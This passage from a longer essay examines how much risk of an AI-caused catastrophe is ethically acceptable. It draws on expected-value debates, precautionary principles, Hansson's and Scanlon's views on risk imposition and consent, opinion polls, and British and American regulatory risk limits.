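Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that Weitzman and Nordhaus hardly disagreed about the evidence. Both thought that a climate catastrophe that ended civilisation was very unlikely, and that nobody could say how unlikely. Weitzman wanted to include such possibilities in the cost-benefit calculation, while Nordhaus wanted to leave them out. More research can't settle that dispute, because it is about which possibilities an economist should count. Nordhaus's policy would be hard to defend for AI, because leaving a catastrophe out of the calculation amounts to setting its probability at zero, and many people who build AI put it well above that.

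### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected value reasoning can also go wrong when the probabilities are precise. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he maximises expected value, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can deliver 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he should hand over the wallet.

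In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations. Another answer is that keeping the wallet might bring an equally vast reward for some reason nobody has thought of, so the two tiny chances cancel out. That answer works less well when there is a reason to favour one side. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday act will change it.

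Arguments about extinction can take the same form. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers an AI model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is 8,000 people, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth. If they count too, the expected toll rises to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström takes such calculations seriously, but he won't condemn a risk on that basis alone. He has also come to see future people as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

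This worry is about tiny probabilities, and most estimates for AI are not tiny. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the calmer voices, gives about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. Häggström puts the current risk in double digits. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to die out in the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. People who choose to work on AI safety are more worried than most, so their answers probably run high. But *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against, or act to prevent, one-in-a-million dangers, which are 20,000 times less likely than Aaronson's estimate for AI.

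A sceptic might object that 10% is no more trustworthy than 1 in 10 quadrillion if both are guesses. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it repeats the earlier objection about unknown probabilities. Pascal's problem is different because his calculation gives the wrong answer even if his probability is right.

The worry does return in two cases. The first is individual choice. One person's career or donation might lower the probability of catastrophe by less than one in a million, so an individual can face something like Pascal's choice even if the overall danger is large. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* separates that question from what governments should do. A government that can change the probability by whole percentage points isn't in Pascal's position. The second case would arise if researchers made AI very safe. If they reduced the probability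 of catastrophe to one in a billion, an argument for still holding back a cure for cancer for the sake of 10¹⁶ possible people would depend entirely on the size of that number.

### Losses that no comfort can repay

Some people reject the calculation for a simpler reason. They think it is wrong to weigh human survival against cheaper goods and faster growth at any exchange rate. Philosophers have two ways of making this objection precise.

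Two things are incommensurable, in the sense that matters here, if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Philosophers such as Ruth Chang test for this with a small improvement. Someone may be unable to say whether a career in music or in medicine would be better for them. If the two were equal, an extra $1,000 a year for the musician would settle it, but usually it doesn't. In the same way, someone might be unable to rank a future with a cure for cancer and a 3% chance of extinction against a future with neither, and adding a cure for migraine might not help. That person has no exchange rate between the benefits and the risk, and so no cutoff probability above which the risk is too high. Incommensurability doesn't count for or against AI, so people have to choose in some other way.

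Lexical priority is a stronger claim. One good has lexical priority over another if even the smallest amount of the first matters more than any amount of the second. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters are the same. John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over income. If survival has lexical priority over comfort, then no amount of comfort can justify any avoidable chance of extinction.

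Nobody lives by strict lexical priority. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. If the chance were 1 in 10³⁰, Häggström would not object, because he takes a greater risk whenever he crosses a street. He thinks that crossing a street also has a greater than 1 in 10³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. Under strict lexical priority, he would have to consider only that chance when deciding whether to go out for milk.

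Governments also accept small chances of disaster. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, which discusses Nordhaus's argument, an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting Earth in any year, and the US government was spending only $4 million a year on tracking the threat. This is weak evidence that people had considered the danger and found it acceptable, because the United States was probably neglecting it. The risk amounts to an average of 3.4 American deaths a year, and at $11.8 million per statistical life, preventing them would be worth about $40 million a year. The United States has since spent far more, including on a mission that changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022.

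Anyone who accepts a small chance of extinction in return for some benefit has in effect put a limit on how bad extinction is relative to that benefit. If a cheaper phone is worth a one in a trillion chance of extinction, then extinction is at most about a trillion times as bad as missing out on the cheaper phone. A defender of lexical priority can avoid this conclusion by ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. Weitzman objects that such thresholds are arbitrary. They also encourage people to divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

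Even without these problems, lexical priority would block only part of the case for AI. It forbids risking human survival for higher incomes, which counts against Jones's calculations that consider only economic growth. But medicine saves lives, so someone who accepts lexical priority can still ask how much risk would be worth taking to save the 62 million people who die each year.

### Precaution and its limits

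A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for action against a serious possible harm before anyone knows its probability. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version leaves room for weighing costs. Stronger versions require the people who want to carry on a dangerous activity to show that it is safe. Häggström takes this stronger position, saying that AI developers should demonstrate that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

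The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to work out when a strong version makes sense. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he started from a rule called maximin: choose the option with the best worst case. As a general rule it is absurd, since the worst case of going to a restaurant is fatal food poisoning and the worst case of staying at home may be only boredom. Gardiner, building on Rawls, argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

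1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic possibilities.

Extinction clearly meets the third condition. The first and fourth hold for someone who takes AI catastrophe seriously but distrusts all the estimates. This position is consistent, because people can have good reasons to think something might happen without knowing how likely it is.

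The second condition causes the most trouble. Someone who already lives comfortably might care little about becoming richer, as people do in Jones's model when γ is 2. But Bostrom's heart patient cares a great deal about surviving, as does anyone with a disease that AI might cure. Gardiner's conditions therefore give much stronger support for caution about AI that makes rich people richer than about AI that saves lives.

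Maximin also supports caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity in a world without advanced AI, both options have the same worst case and the rule favors neither. The natural fix is to pick the option that makes the worst case less likely, but that requires probabilities and leads back to calculations like Binder's, in which people wait only as long as waiting improves humanity's chances.

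Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, objects that strong precaution forbids every option. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he points out that regulation creates risks of its own. A government that keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain the drug is safe protects patients from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. Sunstein argues that strong precaution seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They tend to fear new technologies more than familiar threats, and losses more than missed gains. Applied to AI, strong precaution forbids both a launch, which might kill everyone, and a ban, which might prevent cures or leave humanity without protection against other threats.

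That objection defeats any version of the principle that treats all serious harms alike, but it is weaker against a version restricted to irreversible harms. As Aguirre argued, people who delay AI can still build it later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. The deaths of some people during the delay are also irreversible, but extinction would kill everyone and prevent everything that would have followed. Sunstein himself allows for such cases by supporting a narrower principle against catastrophe, which takes account of the costs of precautions and the new dangers they create.

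### A 2% limit and many releases

If people can't avoid every chance of extinction and won't accept a large one, they need a limit somewhere in between. Aaronson calls his own limit his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. It is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 2%. Readers confused this limit with his separate estimate that AI has about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction.

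Häggström reports that Aaronson defends the 2% limit by pointing to other threats to humanity, which AI might help people survive. Aaronson thinks the race to build AI is at least about as likely to save humanity as to destroy it. Häggström declines to name a limit of his own, saying only that it is far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present danger.

He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, OpenAI might use the same limit for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies might use it for their models. Humanity then has to survive every release. If each one carries a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times:

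| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |

After 35 releases, extinction is more likely than survival, though every company stayed within the limit every time.

Aaronson would accept a 2% risk for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, but no single model is likely to provide all of them, so it would be a mistake to accept 2% for each model. If it takes 35 releases to get there, a total risk of 2% allows each release a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. We could instead judge the risk of each step separately, as Jones does when he compares another year of AI with the growth that year brings. But then the benefits of each step have to justify its risk, and 2% is a very high risk to take for a slightly better model.

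The table assumes that each release is as dangerous as the last, given that humanity has survived so far. This assumption could be too pessimistic. If the risk depends on whether one method of controlling AI works at all, every safe release is some evidence that it does, and the estimated risk of later releases falls. It could also be too optimistic, because each new model is more capable, and a method that controls a weak system may fail on a strong one.

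A limit on each release is also easy to get around. A company that expects a new model to carry a 10% risk could release it as ten smaller upgrades, each with a risk of about 1%, and never exceed a 2% limit. Limiting each company's total risk isn't enough either, since five companies that each reach a 2% limit expose everyone to a combined risk of nearly 10%. The limit has to cover all releases by all companies together, so somebody has to divide the allowed risk among the companies.

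## Who bears the risk, who gains and who agreed

Even a limit that covered every company would leave open who had agreed to it. Häggström's taxi driver at least asks. Before he tries to jump the opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car, he turns to his passengers, who can say no. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new AI model, and names three differences:

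- The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable probability for an AI model.
- Far more is at stake with AI, both in the good it might do and in the number of people it might kill.
- The driver asks permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The missing permission clearly does, because a passenger who objects can make the driver wait, but someone who objects to an AI model can't avoid the risk. Altman would die too if everyone did, but he still needs permission, just as the driver does despite risking his own life.

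Uncertainty about the odds is a weaker point, because the true probability for a single model could be far below 1% or far above it. It matters mainly because it gives people a reason to wait and learn more, and because people can't give informed consent to a risk when nobody knows how likely it is.

The difference in stakes partly supports Altman's argument. A passenger with 40 years left who accepts a 1% risk of death to gain five minutes loses 0.4 years on average, or about five months, which is about 42,000 times the gain. An AI with the same risk would offset that loss if it gave the average person five more months of life. No chatbot does that, but an AI that cured a major disease might. Eight billion deaths are far worse than four, but each person's trade-off is unchanged if the benefits also reach all eight billion. Häggström is right about the stakes only if the death of everyone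 is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, or if fewer people benefit than bear the risk.

### Whose benefit makes up for whose risk

In the taxi, everyone who might die also saves five minutes, but large projects seldom benefit everyone they put at risk. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, therefore separates two ways of comparing risks with benefits. Under collective weighing, a project is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total risks. Under individual weighing, the benefits to each exposed person must exceed the risk to that person. The table applies both tests to an imaginary factory that pollutes the air, with invented figures in days of healthy life.

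| Person | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 50 | 1 | +49 |
| Customer in another town | 20 | 1 | +19 |
| Worker | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Neighbour | 2 | 30 | −28 |
| Total | 87 | 42 | +45 |

The factory passes the collective test easily and fails the individual one because of the neighbour.

Engineers and professional risk analysts normally use the collective test, while people who judge the ethics of clinical trials use the individual one. According to Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, these habits come from tradition and social relations, not from a comparison of the reasons for each test. Calling AI a technology (which would bring in the lenient collective test) or an experiment on the public (which would bring in the strict individual one) therefore does little to settle which test should apply.

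Hansson (2000) also argues in *Seven Myths of Risk* that the collective test conflicts with mainstream economics. Economists usually avoid saying that one person's gain outweighs another's loss, so they won't recommend taking money from a rich person to help a poor one if the rich person objects. Risk analysts, however, let the rich person's factory endanger the poor person against her will if the rich person gains enough, so the poor person loses under both rules.

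Hansson's hardest case for the collective test is a gas leak in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths in the first case and 10 in the second. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and violate his rights. About nine more expected deaths are a lot to accept for that reason, and many people would want the manager to ask the repairman first, since most of the objection disappears if he volunteers.

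### When other people may put you at risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, proposes replacing the collective test with a prima facie right, held by everyone, not to be exposed to risk by others. Such a right holds unless something overrides it, so the main task is to specify what can override it.

A right not to be exposed to risk can't be absolute, because every car slightly raises the danger to everyone nearby and such a right would forbid all traffic. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed doesn't solve the problem, since a stranger's drive to work does nothing for a pedestrian. Hansson instead judges the whole practice rather than the single trip. If everyone may drive, the pedestrian gets permission to expose others to the same risk in return.

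That rule covers only people who exchange similar risks and benefits with each other. But a factory may pollute the air of someone who never buys its products, while she uses products from another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Because people exchange risks and benefits through long chains like this, Hansson widens the rule to any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He then imagines a society where one class lives safely and the other does all the dangerous work, but is still slightly better off than it would be outside society. The wider rule permits this, so he adds that the system must be equitable, giving each person a fair share of the advantages.

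Driving roughly meets the standard that people who bear a risk should also benefit from it. People who never drive still use ambulances and eat food that arrives by truck. Someone who lives on a busy road and gets little from it has a complaint, but a town can respond by adding crossings and lowering speed limits.

Advanced AI has more trouble meeting Hansson's rule. Drivers and pedestrians can change places, but hardly anyone can build an advanced AI model, so people can't accept this risk in exchange for permission to impose the same one, and they need to benefit in some other way. A subsistence farmer a day's walk from the nearest clinic has the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe as a shareholder in Anthropic, and may get almost none of the benefits. Even if she gained slightly overall, the division of the gains would resemble that in the society with two classes. Hansson's rule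 doesn't forbid AI, but it requires companies and governments to make sure that the gains reach people like her, and a forecast of average growth can't ensure that.

Hansson doesn't say how much the system includes, though. If it includes all modern technology, almost everyone benefits from it, and a company could use the benefits of vaccines and electric light to justify a very dangerous project. The farmer can object if the system includes only advanced AI, and this narrower reading is more sensible here because she could keep the vaccines without accepting the AI.

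### Judging by the odds or by the losers

Contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, also rules out adding up benefits across people. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can reject a principle only because of what it does to an individual. In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker in a television transmitter room is getting agonising electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon concludes that the worker should be rescued, however many viewers would be annoyed.

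Contractualists disagree about how much weight to give a person's complaint when the harm is only possible. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand, while *ex post* contractualists look at what will happen to those who end up losing. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying.

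If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, and parents who cared only about their own child would choose it. But about 1,000 children will die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. People who judge a choice by its effect on those who end up worst off therefore choose the safer vaccine. Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon used to judge this way too, but has since changed his position and credits Frick.

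Rüger thinks the change was a mistake. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one weak box, he kills Zeta, who is inside. If he shoots at the 25 strong boxes, the glass stops the bullets but the people inside are left disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. Both kinds of contractualist save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.6 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others. Anyone who judges by prospects should then choose the weak box, even though the person inside will die. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change the choice.

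Judging a risk by what happens to the people it harms has an equally awkward result. Parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes, and over enough flights they are almost certain to maim somebody who never flies. That person's complaint is greater than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train, so air travel would have to stop. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. Contractualists who judge by outcomes can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, but if they judge by prospects, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

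Much of this disagreement disappears when a risk falls on everyone at once. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) compares two ways of endangering 40 million Californians. In one, a roulette wheel picks exactly one of them to die. In the other, a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing them all. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected toll of one death. The wheel is certain to kill someone, and that person has a full complaint against dying. With the gas, no one dies unless everyone does, so both kinds of contractualist reduce each person's complaint to a 40-millionth of a complaint against death.

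As with the gas, if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each of us has 1% of a complaint against death, whichever view is right. People who judge by the losers should therefore find it harder to justify an AI that is certain to kill one unknown person than an AI with a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone, although many people think the second is worse. Appealing to later generations would not help them much. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) argues that, on both views, the case for protecting people in the far future from catastrophe typically rests on extremely weak individual claims.

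Contractualism doesn't clearly favour caution either. Suppose a patient will die this year unless AI produces a cure, which it certainly would if launched. She will die if the launch is delayed, while a launch with a 10% chance of catastrophe gives everyone else a complaint only a tenth as strong as hers. If complaints can never be combined, hers is the strongest, and eight billion people have to run a 10% risk of death for one patient, which hardly anyone would accept. Steuwer allows complaints to be combined when they are serious enough compared with the one on the other side, and a 10% chance of death surely is. But then millions of other patients can combine their complaints too, and the contractualist is back to comparing totals.

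### Who would gain from haste

Many people share the patient's interest in speed, though less strongly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that old and sick people may die before a later, safer launch. People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it works. People who are young, healthy and comfortable have less reason to hurry.

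Bostrom adds prioritarianism, the moral view that a benefit of a given size matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. If the old, the sick and the poor are the worst off, and an early launch is best for them, then the best date for the whole world is earlier than it would be if everyone's interests counted equally. Bostrom also finds that people in poor countries have less time to wait, even though they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the younger population only partly offsets this.

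Old people have the fewest years left but have already lived the most, so whether they are badly off depends on the measure. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it. Total lifespan seems to him a better measure. He suggests that people of about 80 do worst by it in rich countries, because children can expect decades of medical progress. He also rejects the view of life as a cup that is full at about 70, which would likewise give the young priority.

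All of these measures describe people's lives as they would be without AI. If a launch fails, a ten-year-old dies after one of the shortest lives of all. Anyone who gives priority to the people who end up worst off therefore has a strong reason to protect children from a failed launch. Children also die during a delay, so this doesn't settle when to launch, but it weakens the argument that giving priority to the worst-off favors an earlier date.

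The claim about the poor depends on whether the benefits reach them. Suppose that AI brings treatments worth 20 more years of life, and that a person with L years left has a chance s of getting them. Counting only years of life, a launch is good for that person if the catastrophe probability is below

20s / (L + 20s)

| Person | Years left | Chance of treatment | Cutoff probability |
|---|---|---|---|
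| Aged 80, rich country | 9 | 90% | 67% |
| Aged 40, rich country | 42 | 90% | 30% |
| Aged 20, rich country | 60 | 90% | 23% |
| Seriously ill, poor country | 5 | 10% | 29% |
| Aged 20, poor country | 50 | 10% | 4% |

The inputs are invented, but they show that a healthy young person in a poor country could have more reason for caution than anyone in a rich one. Greater wealth would raise that person's cutoff, if it arrived. Whether a launch is acceptable also depends on which of Hansson's two tests is used, because collective weighing can let the 80-year-old's gain make up for the 20-year-old's loss, while individual weighing rules out any launch with a risk above the lowest cutoff, here 4%.

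Even if old people have the strongest claim to new treatments, that is a claim about how to share out benefits. It takes a further argument to show that anyone may risk a child's life to provide those treatments. Many old people might not want children put at risk anyway, because they have grandchildren. Bostrom replies that people's concern for their parents favours going sooner, but he adds that giving old people extra weight might slightly favour waiting, because the people they care about are mostly younger than they are.

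### What could stand in for consent

Doctors ask patients for informed consent before exposing them to risk. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman likewise needs his informed consent to put his life at risk, but he concedes that the medical rule was made for a different situation. In *Informed Consent Out of Context*, Hansson (2006) argues that attempts to extend the rule to engineering and land use have failed. Giving everyone affected a veto would let one person stop a railway, but without a veto people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

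People with vetoes could also block each other's activities. You could forbid me to drive through your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. With AI, a healthy person could veto a launch and a dying person could veto a ban, which would leave no permitted option.

Some philosophers ask instead what reasonable people would agree to. Hansson replies that reasonable people follow different rules when they face risk, and nobody has shown that they would reach the same agreement. Jones's figures support this. For AI that brings only fast growth, the highest acceptable risk is 35% for people with very little risk aversion and 1.9% for people with a lot.

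Häggström asks for the consent of a worldwide majority, which is a more practical substitute. If 60% agreed, though, 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. Democracies do bind minorities, but a minority that loses a vote on taxes can win the next election and change the policy, while extinction can't be reversed. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority, and to vote on a specific plan with a stated level of risk. Nobody has a way to hold such a vote worldwide.

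Elected governments approve dams and power stations without asking every resident. Häggström would accept democratic consent of this kind for AI, but only after elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he thinks neither condition is met today. The leading American companies also answer to a government that only about 4% of humanity lives under, while extinction would kill everyone. A treaty would cover more people, though many of the governments signing it would be unelected.

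Organised public discussion might fill part of the gap. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a proposal to use AI models to draft a kind of global constitution for AI from the views of very many people. The article acknowledges that the result would have limited legitimacy if the participants were unrepresentative, but notes that constitutions respected today also excluded many people at first. A more serious problem is that it considers the heads of AI companies perhaps the best placed to run the process, which would put them in charge of organising consent to their own projects.

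Compensation is meant to make a risk a fair bargain even for people who never agreed to it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Everyone who lives under the flight path has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person they injure, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. The two payments have the same expected value, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that the 50 cents was his compensation.

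Compensation for the risk of extinction would have to be paid in advance, because nobody would be left to receive it afterward. At Jones's US figure of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk of death, compensating eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, roughly seven years of the world's output. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would cost $8 trillion. Using the lower amounts that people in poor countries accept for taking risks would make the total much smaller, but it would also make it cheaper for companies to endanger the poor than the rich.

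Compensation suits smaller harms better, such as lost jobs, because the people harmed are still alive to receive it. It could also meet part of Hansson's demand for fairness if people received shares in the gains before a launch, but it can't let anyone refuse the risk. An agreement between governments, with the gains shared in advance, would probably come closest to consent, because it would give at least some of the people at risk both a say and a benefit.

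### What people say when asked

Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence, and he cites press reports of two polls. In the 2023 American poll, 63% of respondents said regulation should actively try to prevent superintelligent AI. In the January 2025 British poll, 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Campaigners have also collected more than 133,000 signatures for a statement against uncontrolled development of superintelligence, but people who sign statements already feel strongly about the issue.

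The polls count against any claim that the public has tacitly accepted the risk. They don't show how much risk people would accept, because the questions didn't specify the odds of catastrophe or the benefits. Someone who supports a ban today might or might not still support it if the risk were 1 in 10,000 and the benefits included an end to cancer.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future progress in AI is to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports how an audience answered a slightly different version of the question before a talk on the subject. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most,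 so the result is weak evidence of the general public's views.

The gap between the two groups would still matter in a vote. Suppose everyone in both groups would accept a risk of up to 10% in return for AI's benefits. The median researcher, who puts the risk at 5%, would vote for a launch, and the median member of the Harvard audience, who puts it at about 50%, would vote against it. The result would depend on whose estimate the voters believed, even though they all agreed on how much risk was worth taking.

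## What cars, aircraft and nuclear power show

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, yet no country bans cars, because people need them to get to work and to hospital. Supporters of AI sometimes generalize from this. They argue that society permits activities that kill people when they are useful enough, so it should permit AI, which is extremely useful, on the same terms.

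The argument leaves out the conditions on which society accepts dangerous activities. However useful flying is, an airline can carry passengers only in an aircraft whose manufacturer has shown a regulator how it could fail and how rarely it would. Investigators study every serious crash, and the regulator can ground all aircraft of the same type. Regulators have expressed several of these conditions as numbers, so we can check whether AI meets them.

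### What people put up with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident statistics how much danger people accept in return for an activity's benefits. He assumed that society reaches a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the death toll of a long-established activity would reflect that balance. He measured danger as the chance of death per hour of exposure, and benefit as the money people spent on the activity or the income it brought them.

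Starr found that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the danger for twice the benefit. He also found that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times more danger from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

Under the third-power rule, a technology with ten times the benefit could be a thousand times as dangerous and still be acceptable, which would favor AI companies. But hardly anyone chooses to face the risk of an AI catastrophe, and by Starr's ratio, an imposed risk must be about a thousand times smaller than a chosen one to be accepted, which cancels that increase. An American has roughly a 1 in 8,500 chance of dying on the roads each year. If driving is a chosen risk, Starr's ratio implies that people would accept an imposed risk with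 the same benefit only at about 1 in 8.5 million.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues questioned Starr's starting point. People may put up with a danger because they don't know about it, have no alternative or have no say, and none of these makes the danger acceptable. The researchers asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, surgery and nuclear power. They thought most of the current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived were only weakly related to the benefits. Risk and benefit were clearly related only after the participants adjusted each risk to a level they would accept.

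So people will accept more danger for more benefit, as Starr believed, but the dangers they live with aren't a reliable guide to how much more. The original study surveyed only 76 members of one organisation, a small and unusual sample. But almost forty years later, researchers repeated it with a more diverse group of Americans and found nearly the same ranking of risks. Dread had become more important. It depended more than before on whether people choose a risk and can control it, and they would have little choice or control in an AI catastrophe.

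### Limits in numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the boundaries between the bands for risks of death, and the table compares them with two American standards.

| Risk | Limit or goal |
|---|---|
| Britain: death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Britain: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
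| Britain: level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Britain: an accident at one major site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US nuclear power: death of a neighbour soon after an accident | about 1 in 2 million a year |
| US nuclear power: death of a neighbour from cancer | about 1 in 500,000 a year |
| Aviation: each failure that could destroy an aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

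A risk in the tolerable band is legal only if the people who create it make it as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a chemical works exposes each of 2,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death a year, half the limit for the public. A new containment system would reduce that chance to 1 in 50,000, cutting expected deaths from 0.1 to 0.04 a year and saving 1.2 lives over 20 years. At HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million for each death prevented, the system is worth £1.2 million. If it costs £2 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The British rule would probably still require it, because the owner may refuse only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

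If the risk to each neighbour were 1 in 5,000, it would be above the limit, and the owner could not use the value of the chemicals to justify it. HSE treats such a risk as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", and would rule the activity out unless the owner could reduce the risk or there were exceptional reasons to continue. Benefits can therefore normally justify a risk only if it is below the limit.

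The numbers come more from experience and politics than from theory. HSE first published its thinking on tolerable risk in 1988, after a public inquiry recommended that it explain the risks of nuclear power. It based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged that risk only just tolerable, after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says the risks in most industries are much lower. In 1999–2000 a British construction worker had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers.

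Public concern can also lead to stricter rules than the level of risk alone would. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, although the risk had historically been low.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk that people living near a plant already face of dying in an accident or from cancer. It also wanted the risk to society to be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity, so a nuclear plant has to compare well with its alternatives as well as with having no power. A plant that misses one of these goals doesn't automatically lose its licence. The legal minimum is adequate protection, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when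 it decides what that requires.

Such terms can change. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed dropping the principle that operators must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the existing dose limits. The agency argues that the principle adds cost and complexity without measurably improving safety. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the principle had made regulation a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, though still within the limits.

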